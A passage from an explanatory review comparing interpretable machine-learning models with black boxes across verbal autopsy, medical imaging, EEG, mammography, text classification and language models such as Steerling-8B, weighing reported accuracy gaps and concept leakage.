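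### What a closed list contributes

A simple model can do much worse than a black box even when there are few possible answers. Handwritten digits have only ten, yet Breiman's random forest classified them far more accurately than a single tree did. The inputs were numbers describing an image, and nobody had turned them into named signs such as "has a closed loop".

In verbal autopsy, doctors have described the symptoms of each disease, and designers have turned those descriptions into questions. The relative and interviewer do the hard part of recognizing that someone had convulsions or a lump in the neck, so the model only has to weigh the answers. Similarly, the P/S ratio in seismology reduces a long recording to one number with a known physical meaning. Hoadley's credit scorecards had a similar advantage because they were built on ready-made characteristics.

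Weak information could also explain why Tariff tied with the forest. Physicians in Chu's data rated about 30% of adult interviews as poor or very poor evidence of the cause, and every model was less accurate on those. If the answers contain little information about the cause, a complex model can extract little more than a simple one. The consortium's results fit both explanations.

### Overlapping signs, missing causes and doubtful labels

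Named signs help only if they differ between causes. A better algorithm can't separate two diseases if relatives would describe them identically. Malaria, pneumonia and sepsis, for example, can all cause fever and rapid decline in a child. GPT-4o identified 17% of the pneumonia deaths in the tissue-sample study and labelled 20% of them as malaria. By contrast, GPT-5 identified between 90% and 94% of deaths from pregnancy and childbirth at three of the consortium's six sites.

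A model that chooses from a closed list also cannot identify a cause missing from that list. Tariff always chooses the best-ranked cause, so it would have assigned the first COVID-19 deaths to something else, such as pneumonia. Designers add catch-all categories like "other non-communicable diseases", but these have no distinctive symptoms, and that category had some of the largest errors in Murray and colleagues' study. In seismology, a model that can output only "earthquake" or "explosion" will mislabel a mine collapse.

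The labels may be wrong. In Sierra Leone, two doctors reading the same interview initially agreed on 85% of child malaria deaths but only 20% of adult cancer deaths. When South African doctors called a cause "indeterminate" from the interview alone, they could name the cause in 83% of cases after seeing medical records. A model trained on doctors' opinions can learn their mistakes, and testing it against those opinions won't reveal them. The consortium's strict criteria avoided much of this problem, but most deaths that met them occurred in hospitals, whereas countries mainly need verbal autopsy for people who die at home.

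Error rates also vary by country. *Country specific estimates of misclassification rates* (2026) reports that InterVA, InSilicoVA and a third algorithm misclassify deaths often enough to bias estimates of how many people die of each cause, and that corrections are less accurate when they ignore differences between countries. With Tariff, a health ministry can at least compare the tariff for a symptom with what local families report, and replace the tariff if the two disagree.

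## Reading medical images and brain recordings

A single pixel in a medical image or a single voltage in a brain recording means nothing by itself, unlike the answer to a question about a lump in the neck. The same gray dot could belong to a tumor or to healthy tissue, and shifting a picture slightly to one side changes most of its pixels without changing what it shows. A scorecard with points for each pixel would be inaccurate and unreadable. The raw numbers must first be turned into useful features, and neural networks usually produce the most accurate ones.

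Most "interpretable" image models are therefore hybrids. A large network turns the image into intermediate features that a person can inspect, and a simple final layer combines them. A reader can follow the final layer but not the network. By a strict standard, these models are still black boxes, as are the foundation models that average the outcomes of similar past borrowers. The hybrids are better described as partly transparent, and their value depends on whether the intermediate features represent what they appear to represent.

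### Prototype networks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It works in three steps:

1. A convolutional network, a standard type of image network, divides the photo into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of at least 128 numbers.
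2. The model stores ten prototypes per species, each of which is the description of a patch from a training photo. For each prototype j, it finds the closest patch in the new photo and converts the distance d into a similarity: s_j = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite.
3. It adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species k, and converts the scores into probabilities: score_k = Σ w_kj s_j.

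One photo of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity score of 3.954 with a stored image of a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 with a stored image of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A user can look at both stored images, see which part of the new photo matched each one, and check the addition.

During training, two extra penalties pull each photo's patches towards prototypes of its own species and push them away from prototypes of other species. A prototype starts as a list of numbers that matches no real picture, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species. It then refits the final weights and shrinks those that link a prototype to other species, so the model relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

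Chen and colleagues added prototypes to six standard networks and compared each result with the ordinary version, using photos cropped to the bird.

| Underlying network | Ordinary version: accuracy | With prototypes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

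Prototypes improved the two weakest networks and made the other four less accurate, by up to 3.5 points. The best prototype network was 2.1 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Adding the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy on cropped photos to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a leading black box. But combining three ordinary networks might have raised their accuracy too, and the combined prototype model has 6,000 prototypes to inspect. On uncropped photos, the combined prototype model reached 80.8%, almost six points below the best deep network that Chen and colleagues list.

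*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, traces their reputation for interpretability to three claims: the final layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design. The third needs evidence, because the network alone determines which patches count as similar. Someone who sees two matching wings might assume that the wing bars matched, when the network matched them on color or blur. Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, call the interpretability of such models "deceiving" because nothing requires the models' measure of similarity to agree with human judgment.

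Chen and colleagues checked which patches were closest to each prototype. The patches generally showed the same body part, and most of the exceptions were pieces of background, which an analyst can remove. A wing prototype therefore usually matches wings, but the check doesn't show which property of the wing matters. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this gap by measuring how much properties such as color, shape and texture contribute to a match. These measurements are themselves a post-hoc explanation, so they describe only approximately how the network computes similarity.

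### Brain recordings in intensive care

Hospitals use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, to detect seizures in critically ill patients. The recordings are hard to read. When 124 raters classified them as a seizure, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or "other", pairs of raters agreed only 52% of the time on average.

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a prototype network for this task called ProtoPMed-EEG. Its prototypes are whole 50-second recordings instead of patches. The network describes each recording with 1,275 numbers and computes its similarity to a prototype from the angle between the two descriptions:

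s_j = 64 × cos(angle)

Descriptions score 64 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The final layer is again a weighted sum, score_k = Σ w_kj s_j. The model has 45 prototypes. Each of the six categories has five, and each of the 15 pairs of categories has one because many recordings fall between two patterns.

The researchers trained and tested the model on 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, and took the raters' most common answer as correct. Its average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the leading black box. For seizures, the model scored 0.87 and SPaRCNet scored 0.86.

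Barnett and colleagues report that ProtoPMed-EEG's lead over SPaRCNet is statistically significant, but it is safer to treat the two models as tied. Many recordings come from the same patients, and when they resampled patients instead of recordings, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUC in only 77% of the samples. It also started from SPaRCNet's trained weights and used 50 seconds of each recording, while SPaRCNet was designed for ten. The extra context could account for the whole lead. The experiment does show that a prototype layer can be added to a strong black box without reducing its accuracy. At a second hospital, where raters labelled 1,500 new recordings, ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUC fell to 0.85.

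Eight people then classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the model's help and once without. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, but no EEG specialists. Their average accuracy was 47% alone and 71% with help, and each of them did better with help. Practice doesn't explain the improvement, because the three who had help first were still 20 percentage points more accurate with it than when they later worked alone.

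However, the study can't show that the prototypes caused the improvement. The screen showed a similar stored recording beside a bar chart of the model's predicted probabilities, so participants could have copied the top prediction. A third condition with only the bar chart would have separated the two effects. The 100 recordings were also probably easier than the usual mix, because experts largely agreed on them.

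When the researchers tested the similarity measure, an average of 71% of a recording's ten nearest neighbors shared its majority label, compared with 65% in SPaRCNet. The measure therefore groups recordings by diagnosis somewhat better, though one participant complained that the model struggled most with finding comparable recordings. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor must still guess how much the height or spacing of the waves contributed to a match. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2026) later applied a related design to the brief discharges that help doctors diagnose epilepsy.

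### Breast cancer risk from left-right differences

Mirai is a black box that predicts a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from four screening X-rays, two of each breast. One network extracts features from each image, a transformer combines the features, and further layers estimate risk factors and yearly risks. Its developers trained it on 210,819 exams from Massachusetts General Hospital, according to *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*.

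Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, found part of what Mirai relies on. They replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, so that the two sides were identical. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. This suggested that it depends heavily on differences between the breasts, so the team built a simpler model, AsymMirai, that uses nothing else:

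1. Mirai's image network describes each location in each X-ray with a list of numbers.
2. The model flips one side to line it up with the other and measures how much the descriptions differ at each location.
3. For each of the two viewing angles, it finds the small window with the largest difference.
4. It averages the two largest differences to get the risk score.

*VMRA-MaR* (2025), which extends the idea to a series of exams over time, writes the difference at location (h, w) as a distance. With L for the left side's features and R for the flipped right side's, the calculation is:

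D(h, w) = √(Σ_c (L_c(h, w) − R_c(h, w))²)

score = (largest D from angle 1 + largest D from angle 2) / 2

A radiologist can see the chosen window on the X-ray and judge whether the difference there is worrying. The features L and R are still not interpretable, so the map shows where the breasts differ but not how.

Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on 41,988 screening exams from Emory University's collection, taken from 16,314 women. Fewer women had enough follow-up for the longer periods.

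| Years ahead | AsymMirai: AUC | Mirai: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

AsymMirai's developers describe its performance as similar to Mirai's, but the AUC gap of about 0.05 is statistically significant in every year and large for this task. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a separate comparison in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and a standard clinical risk model had 0.61. If Mirai had the same advantage over the clinical model at Emory, AsymMirai would lose most of it. AsymMirai was also trained on other patients from the Emory collection, so Mirai might be further ahead if it were retrained there too.

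The two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.7, so left-right differences account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's predictions. *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) supports the idea that such differences precede cancer. It estimates an "age" for each breast from its X-ray, and in two datasets the two ages differed more in women who later developed cancer.

AsymMirai's maps did help the researchers recognize some false alarms. In one case the window had landed on a difference caused by an implant missing from one image, and in another on a badly positioned breast. The researchers also found that the model did much better when the window stayed in nearly the same place from one exam to the next, with a three-year AUC of 0.92. But only five of the 549 women who met this condition developed cancer, so the figure is very uncertain.

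An interpretable final step can't correct weaknesses in the features it uses. AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women, while Mirai's was 0.69 and 0.77. Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's disparity to the image network it took from Mirai, because African American patients supplied under 4% of that network's training data. *Mammo-FM* (2025) replaces this network with one pretrained on mammograms and radiology text, and trains the AsymMirai design partly to imitate Mirai's predictions.

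### Concept bottleneck models

Prototypes show a user an example but don't name what it has in common with the new image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use named features instead. Their model has two parts:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The first part, g, is a large network that turns the image x into a score for each of a fixed list of concepts. The second part, f, predicts the label from those scores alone. For knee X-rays, the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. For the same 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues used, the 112 concepts include wing color and beak shape.

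In the bird model, f is a single linear layer:

score_k = b_k + Σ w_kj c_j

Here c_j is the score for concept j, and w_kj is its weight for species k. In the X-ray model, f is a small three-layer network, so a reader can see its ten inputs but can't add up their effects. Replacing f with a linear layer left accuracy about the same. In both models g is opaque, so a radiologist can see that the X-ray model scored "bone spur" highly but can't see why it did.

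There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training fits f on the true concepts, while sequential training fits it on the concept scores from an already trained g. Joint training fits both parts at once, minimizing the label error plus λ times the concept error. In the results below, lower numbers are better.

| Model | Knee X-rays: RMSE | Birds: error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept model, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
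| Concept model, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Concept model, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network, also trained to predict concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The concept model matches or slightly beats the best black box on X-rays, but makes 3.7 more errors per hundred photos on birds. The difference is probably because radiologists use the ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so a model that predicts them well has nearly all the information needed to assign the grade. Bird species can differ in ways that the 112 attributes leave out.

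Good concepts can also reduce the need for data. The sequential X-ray model did about as well with a quarter of the images as the ordinary network did with all of them. Koh and colleagues derive a limit for a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the training set is very large:

(concept model's excess error) / (ordinary model's excess error) ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

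Excess error is the part of a model's error that better training could remove. Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise in the labels and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and labels four times as noisy as the concepts, the concept model's excess error is at most 21% of the ordinary model's. The advantage disappears if the concepts are much noisier than the labels.

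Users can also correct a concept and let the model recalculate. Replacing two concept scores with the true values cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These simulated corrections came from the dataset, so the result doesn't show how well a radiologist working with the model would do. In another test, the researchers pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, and the joint concept model's to 48.2%. The concept model relied less on the background because several species share each concept.

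### Concept leakage

A concept score can carry information about things other than the named concept, a problem researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a network gave "bone spur" a score of 0.81 for knees from one hospital and 0.83 for similar knees from another. The final layer could use the difference to identify the hospital, while a radiologist would see only two high scores for bone spurs.

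Koh and colleagues encountered a form of this problem. When they set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, which gave concept accuracy little weight in training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the final predictions slightly worse. The final layer had learned to use scores that no longer measured the concepts they were named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also warns that results depend heavily on λ.

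The bird labels make leakage harder to notice. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues labeled every photo of a species with the attributes that most photos of that species had. A network could then recognize the species directly and output its standard list of attributes, including ones that the photo doesn't show. Concept models trained on these photos depend heavily on this cleaning step, according to *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023).

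In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced sensible concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Concept models still classified everyday photographs from 100 categories with over 85% accuracy, about the same as with relevant concepts.

The cause is basic algebra. Many recent models compute the concept scores as a linear function of a pretrained network's features, W_c f(x), and then apply a second linear layer, W_f. But

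W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x) = W f(x)

so the two layers are equivalent to a single one that never mentions concepts. With enough independent concepts, the second layer can completely undo the first. The displayed weights are real, but the names attached to them explain nothing.

Tapli and colleagues propose several repairs. They put a nonlinear step inside the part that computes the concepts, which prevents the layers from merging and makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts. They also check a concept list before training by measuring whether a few concepts stand out for each image or all get similar scores. To recover lost accuracy, they train the final layer partly to imitate a linear probe, a weighted sum of the pretrained network's features.

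The nonlinear step removes the algebraic shortcut, but the scores are still continuous numbers and could carry hidden information. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written caption and trains the classifier separately from the captioning stage. A caption in ordinary words can't carry small differences between scores. The choice of words could still favor one label for reasons the caption doesn't state, but a person can read everything the classifier receives.

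### Models built on large pretrained networks

Koh and colleagues needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Newer designs often avoid this by using CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions that can score how well any phrase fits any picture. Most also leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a small part on top of it.

The accuracy gap remains. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and Oikarinen, 2026) describes a concept model built on CLIP. The model was on average 3.94% less accurate than CLIP after both had adapted to the target dataset. Without that adaptation, the gap was 9.84%. One explanation is that a concept list fitted to one set of categories omits distinctions that matter for another.

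On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs, the gap can be smaller. *AtomEx* (2026) reports that InfoDisent, a method that replaces a network's final layer with a more interpretable one, reduces the accuracy of a common vision transformer from 81.1% to 79.2%, or 19 more mistakes per 1,000 photos. Some black boxes are more accurate than this transformer, so the gap to the best one is probably wider.

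Zimmermann and colleagues report no loss at all on bird species and car models, where the categories differ in small details. Their DINO-QPM adds a small trained network to DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled images. From the small network's output, an optimization step selects 50 features for the whole task and assigns exactly five to each category:

score_k = sum of the five features assigned to category k

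DINO-QPM gives every feature a weight of one, so it is simpler than most scorecards. The Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, and the model tells them apart by the fifth. For the Brewer's blackbird, this feature responds to the beak, which bird experts also use. DINO-QPM is more accurate than a linear probe on DINOv2, but the comparison favors it because the probe has no extra trained network. A black box with such a network, or one in which DINOv2 was also retrained, would be a stronger baseline.

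DINO-QPM's features have no names, so users must work out their meaning from where they respond in each image. Zimmermann and colleagues measure how much of that response falls inside the bird's outline, and use a training penalty to make the response less scattered. The measurement confirms that a feature responds to the bird, but people might still disagree about what it detects.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested this kind of understanding directly, using human participants to study six vision transformers. The features of every large pretrained model were generally harder for people to interpret than those of an older model of the same size that had learned from labelled images. Greater accuracy didn't explain the difference. Features were easier to interpret when they responded to a small area of the image and when the model's broad groupings of images resembled human ones.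 DINO-QPM's penalty encourages features to respond to small areas, so designers may be able to make pretrained features easier to understand without losing accuracy.

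## Classifying and generating text

Words already mean something to a reader, unlike pixels or voltages, so a text model can use them as inputs without a network to find features first. A model that counts words sometimes matches a large language model at sorting texts into known categories, but no model that a person can read in full writes text nearly as well as a large language model does.

### Counting words

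The standard transparent model for text is a logistic regression whose inputs are word counts, with one weight per word. For example, a model for film reviews might have a constant of zero and weights of 1.2 for "good", −0.4 for "not" and −1.5 for "dull". The review "dull, not good" then totals −0.7, which means a 33% chance of being positive. Anyone can check the sum, but the model ignores word order, so "good, not dull" also gets 33%.

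Analysts usually replace the raw counts with TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. They can also give short phrases their own weights, so that "not good" counts as a single item. But many phrases occur too rarely to be given a reliable weight. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) points out that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases. In one of its datasets, of sentences from financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training data occurred only once.

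A word-count model can have tens of thousands of weights, but a reader can look up any word's weight or list the words that contributed most to one decision.

### Topics, sentiment and questions

*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) compares word-count models with nine language models on 22 datasets. The language models were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples. The paper scores models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and then averages over the categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The table shows the better of two linear models and the best of the nine language models on seven of the datasets.

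| Task | Words per text | Best linear model | Best language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers, 11 fields | 201 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 |
| Newsgroup posts, 20 topics | 96 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 0.6 |
| News articles, 4 topics (AG News) | 37 | 91.8 | 95.7 | 3.9 |
| Yelp reviews, good or bad | 132 | 94.9 | 99.4 | 4.5 |
| Medical abstracts, 23 categories | 154 | 72.9 | 83.1 | 10.2 |
| Film-review sentences, good or bad (SST2) | 19 | 79.1 | 96.5 | 17.4 |
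| Questions, 6 kinds of answer (TREC) | 10 | 68.8 | 96.1 | 27.3 |

A single word is often enough to identify a topic. A post that mentions "goalie", for example, is probably about hockey. But one question about a play can ask for a person and another about the same play can ask for a date, so knowing the topic does little to help classify them. The question dataset is also small, with about 6,000 short texts, and the language models had already learned a lot about English beforehand.

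The kind of label explains only part of the gap. Across the whole benchmark, the median gap was 8.5 points on the 11 datasets that Cunha and colleagues class as topics and about 17 points on the eight they class as sentiment. Yet the gap was 10 points on medical abstracts and under five on Yelp reviews. Yelp reviews are about seven times as long as the film-review sentences. A long review usually repeats its opinion, so misreading one "not" matters less.

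None of the 22 datasets tests irony or entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). Word-count models should do badly on both. An ironic review can use the same words as a sincere one, and "the dog bit the man" has the same words as "the man bit the dog" but does not follow from it. Some researchers use word-count models to find out how much context matters. *Forgotten Words* (2026), a paper on detecting dementia from speech, treats a strong score from such a model as a sign that individual words predict the label, and a weaker score as a sign that the task needs context.

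Language models can also classify text from a written instruction, without labelled examples. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 classified AG News articles with 89.7% accuracy, against 80.0% for a word-count model trained on only 400 articles. Cunha and colleagues trained a word-count model on about 100,000 articles, and it scored 91.8. This suggests that much of a prompted model's lead on easy topics comes from a shortage of labelled examples. It does not show that counting words is better, because the two studies used different test articles and slightly different scores, and stronger language models exist.

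### Using a language model only during training

If a language model knows that "dreadful" and "awful" mean much the same, an analyst can use that knowledge to set the weights of a transparent model and then leave the language model out. Singh and colleagues call the results Aug-imodels. Their main version, Aug-GAM, works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT, an early language model, on the labelled texts.
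2. Split each text into short phrases, and use BERT to turn each phrase, on its own, into a list of numbers, φ(phrase).
3. Add up the lists for a text and fit one set of weights, w, to the total: log-odds = b + w · Σ φ(phrase).
4. Store a single number for each phrase, w · φ(phrase), and discard BERT.

The finished model is a dictionary of phrases and their weights. Because every phrase shares the same w, the method can give a sensible weight to a phrase that occurs only once in the training data. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of ordinary phrase counts (the better of raw counts and TF-IDF) and the fine-tuned BERT.

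| Model | Financial news | Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | Film reviews (SST2) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 85.0% | 75.9% | 83.4% | 89.2% |
| Aug-GAM | 92.8% | 81.6% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 98.0% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Aug-GAM closes between 39% and 60% of the gap between phrase counts and BERT on the first three datasets, but hardly any of it on tweets. The remaining four to six points probably come mostly from interactions between phrases, which an additive model like Aug-GAM can't use. Newer language models are also more accurate than BERT, so Aug-GAM is now further behind the best black box. An organization could use both models. When Singh and colleagues used Aug-GAM for the half of the texts where it was most confident and BERT for the rest, accuracy fell by only about half a point on average.

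A second version, Aug-Tree, builds a decision tree. It checks whether a review contains any phrase from a list that GPT-3 suggested, such as "bad", "poor" or "dull", where an ordinary tree would check for "not good". It was less accurate than Aug-GAM on every dataset.

Later projects apply the idea to tables. Butler and colleagues describe two methods, CAAFE and LLM-FE, in which a language model writes short programs that compute new input columns. The programs run without the language model, and a person can read them.

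### Classifiers that keep the language model

Butler and colleagues' own method needs a language model for every prediction. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it contains sports terms, and answers them for each training example. A logistic regression combines the answers. Over 15 rounds, the language model receives the texts the classifier misclassified and replaces the least useful questions.

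On AG News, the method reached 81.3%, well below the 89.7% the same language model reached by choosing a topic directly. On a set of online comments with seven emotions, the method scored 41.0% and the language model 38.7%, but each test used only 100 comments, so that lead could easily be chance. The largest difference was on FICO's home-equity data, which the researchers had converted to text. Asked directly, the language model was right 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing, because it labelled about four in five applicants as risky. The ten questions raised accuracy to 69.0%. Additive models trained on the full table reach about 74% without a language model.

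*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the concept bottleneck design from image models. ChatGPT proposes a list of concepts for each category, 208 in total for film reviews, and the language model RoBERTa learns to score every text on them. Accuracy was within 0.6 points of an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa's on four datasets, and slightly higher on two of them.

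One training step makes these concept scores hard to trust. Before teaching RoBERTa the concepts, the researchers set each concept's score to zero in every text outside the category ChatGPT had proposed it for. If "strong acting" came from the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praised the acting would count as not mentioning it. The scores therefore reveal the category as well as the concept, much like the cleaned-up attributes in the bird models. Without this step, accuracy was one to five points lower.

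### Why no readable model writes well

A language model generates text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens. A model generating text has to get nearly every word right, while a news classifier chooses between four answers and can miss several clues without changing its choice.

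The right next word often depends on distant text. A closing bracket in a program must match one that may have opened hundreds of tokens earlier, and a name in a story depends on which characters are in the room. No list of phrases can cover such cases, because the number of possible phrases multiplies with every added word. A model must also store millions of facts that it might need, such as the answer that completes "The capital of Peru is". Even if someone could write all these facts out in plain sentences, there would be too many for anyone to read.

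Researchers have therefore tried to make parts of a language model readable. An early attempt, *Backpack Language Models* (2023), gives each word several "sense vectors", lists of numbers that represent different ways in which the word affects what follows. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) writes the calculation as a weighted sum:

o = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓj C(x_j)_ℓ

Here C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the j-th word so far, α_ℓj is its weight, and the total o determines the probabilities for the next word. A sense vector always favors the same next words, so a reader can list them. One sense, for example, links verbs to their usual objects. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of GPT-2 small, an ordinary transformer with 124 million. The loss measures how little probability a model gave to the words that came next. But a separate transformer, as opaque as any other,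 computes the weights α from the whole text, so a reader can see which senses received large weights but not why.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to simplify the transformer itself. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which a person can try to trace.

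To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a part of the model) that could still do it well. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. Early in the model, one signal marks the position of an opening quotation mark and another shows whether it is single or double. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the quotation must close. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. This happened in both the full sparse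 model and ordinary transformers of similar ability, which is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit correctly.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. They also explained only a tiny part of each model. They worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some of the neurons in these circuits have other functions in other contexts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of a sparse model's remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, but this does not explain how the weights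 work together to produce a paragraph.

### Steerling-8B

Another approach keeps an ordinary dense network and adds a layer of concepts near the output. Sun and colleagues built a chatbot this way and report that it performs as well as standard models. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied a similar design to protein sequences. According to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), the largest public model of any interpretable design is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, with about eight billion parameters.

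Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. A transformer first summarizes the text at each position as a list of numbers, h. The concept layer then splits h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are more than 33,000 topics and styles that the team's software labelled throughout the training text. The model learns about three times as many unknown concepts without labels. At most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at once. The residual is whatever is left over. Because the model's last step is linear, the score for each possible token is also a sum of three parts, and a user can list the concepts that raised or lowered it.

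The sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless, because the residual is defined as h minus the concepts. The share of the score that comes from the concepts is more informative. In the base model it is 88%, measured by the size of each part, but that figure includes the unknown concepts. The team kept the residual but randomly removed it some of the time during training so that the model would rely on it less. When they removed it entirely from a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing scores 25%.

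The concept layer holds about 4% of the parameters. The rest belong to the transformer that computes h and so determines which concepts are active. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

The comparison of Steerling-8B with ordinary open models of similar size uses average scores on seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

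| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call the Steerling-8B base model competitive because it is within about 10% of the other models' average, and those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But it trails the best of them by almost 16 points, and the instruction version trails Llama 3 by 22. These gaps don't show how much interpretability lowers performance, because Steerling-8B also had less training and, at first, little mathematics or code to learn from.

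A fairer test is to train the same network with and without the concept layer. The team did this with much smaller models and concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. The evidence for this is weak. In the smallest models, the concept layer makes up most of the parameters, which raises their loss and makes improvement with scale look faster than it is. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited training, models with the layer would end up with a much lower loss than models without it. That is implausible, because the lowest possible loss should depend on how predictable the text is, not on the design of the model. Training an otherwise identical eight-billion-parameter model without the concept layer would settle the question more directly.

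Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes. The team scored this steering out of 2 for its balance of relevance and fluency. It scored 1.02 on an earlier version of the model and 1.15 after further training, about the same as the 1.16 that the earlier version scored when the prompt named the concept. Correcting mistakes may be harder. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study that tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, concludes that interpretability methods could not correct the models' errors, even though the internal representations were nearly perfect.

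## Forecasting weather, prices and world events

Transparent models come close to black boxes on some forecasts of prices, weather and wars, and are far behind on others. Unlike credit scores and hospital risk scores, which are about one person, these forecasts are about quantities tracked over months or decades, so past values are often the best input.

### Prices and demand

Some forecasting methods are simple enough for anyone with a spreadsheet to check. The simplest repeat an old value. A naive forecast uses today's sales as the prediction for tomorrow, and a seasonal naive forecast uses last Monday's sales for next Monday. Exponential smoothing is slightly more complicated, because it averages all the past values and gives older ones less weight.

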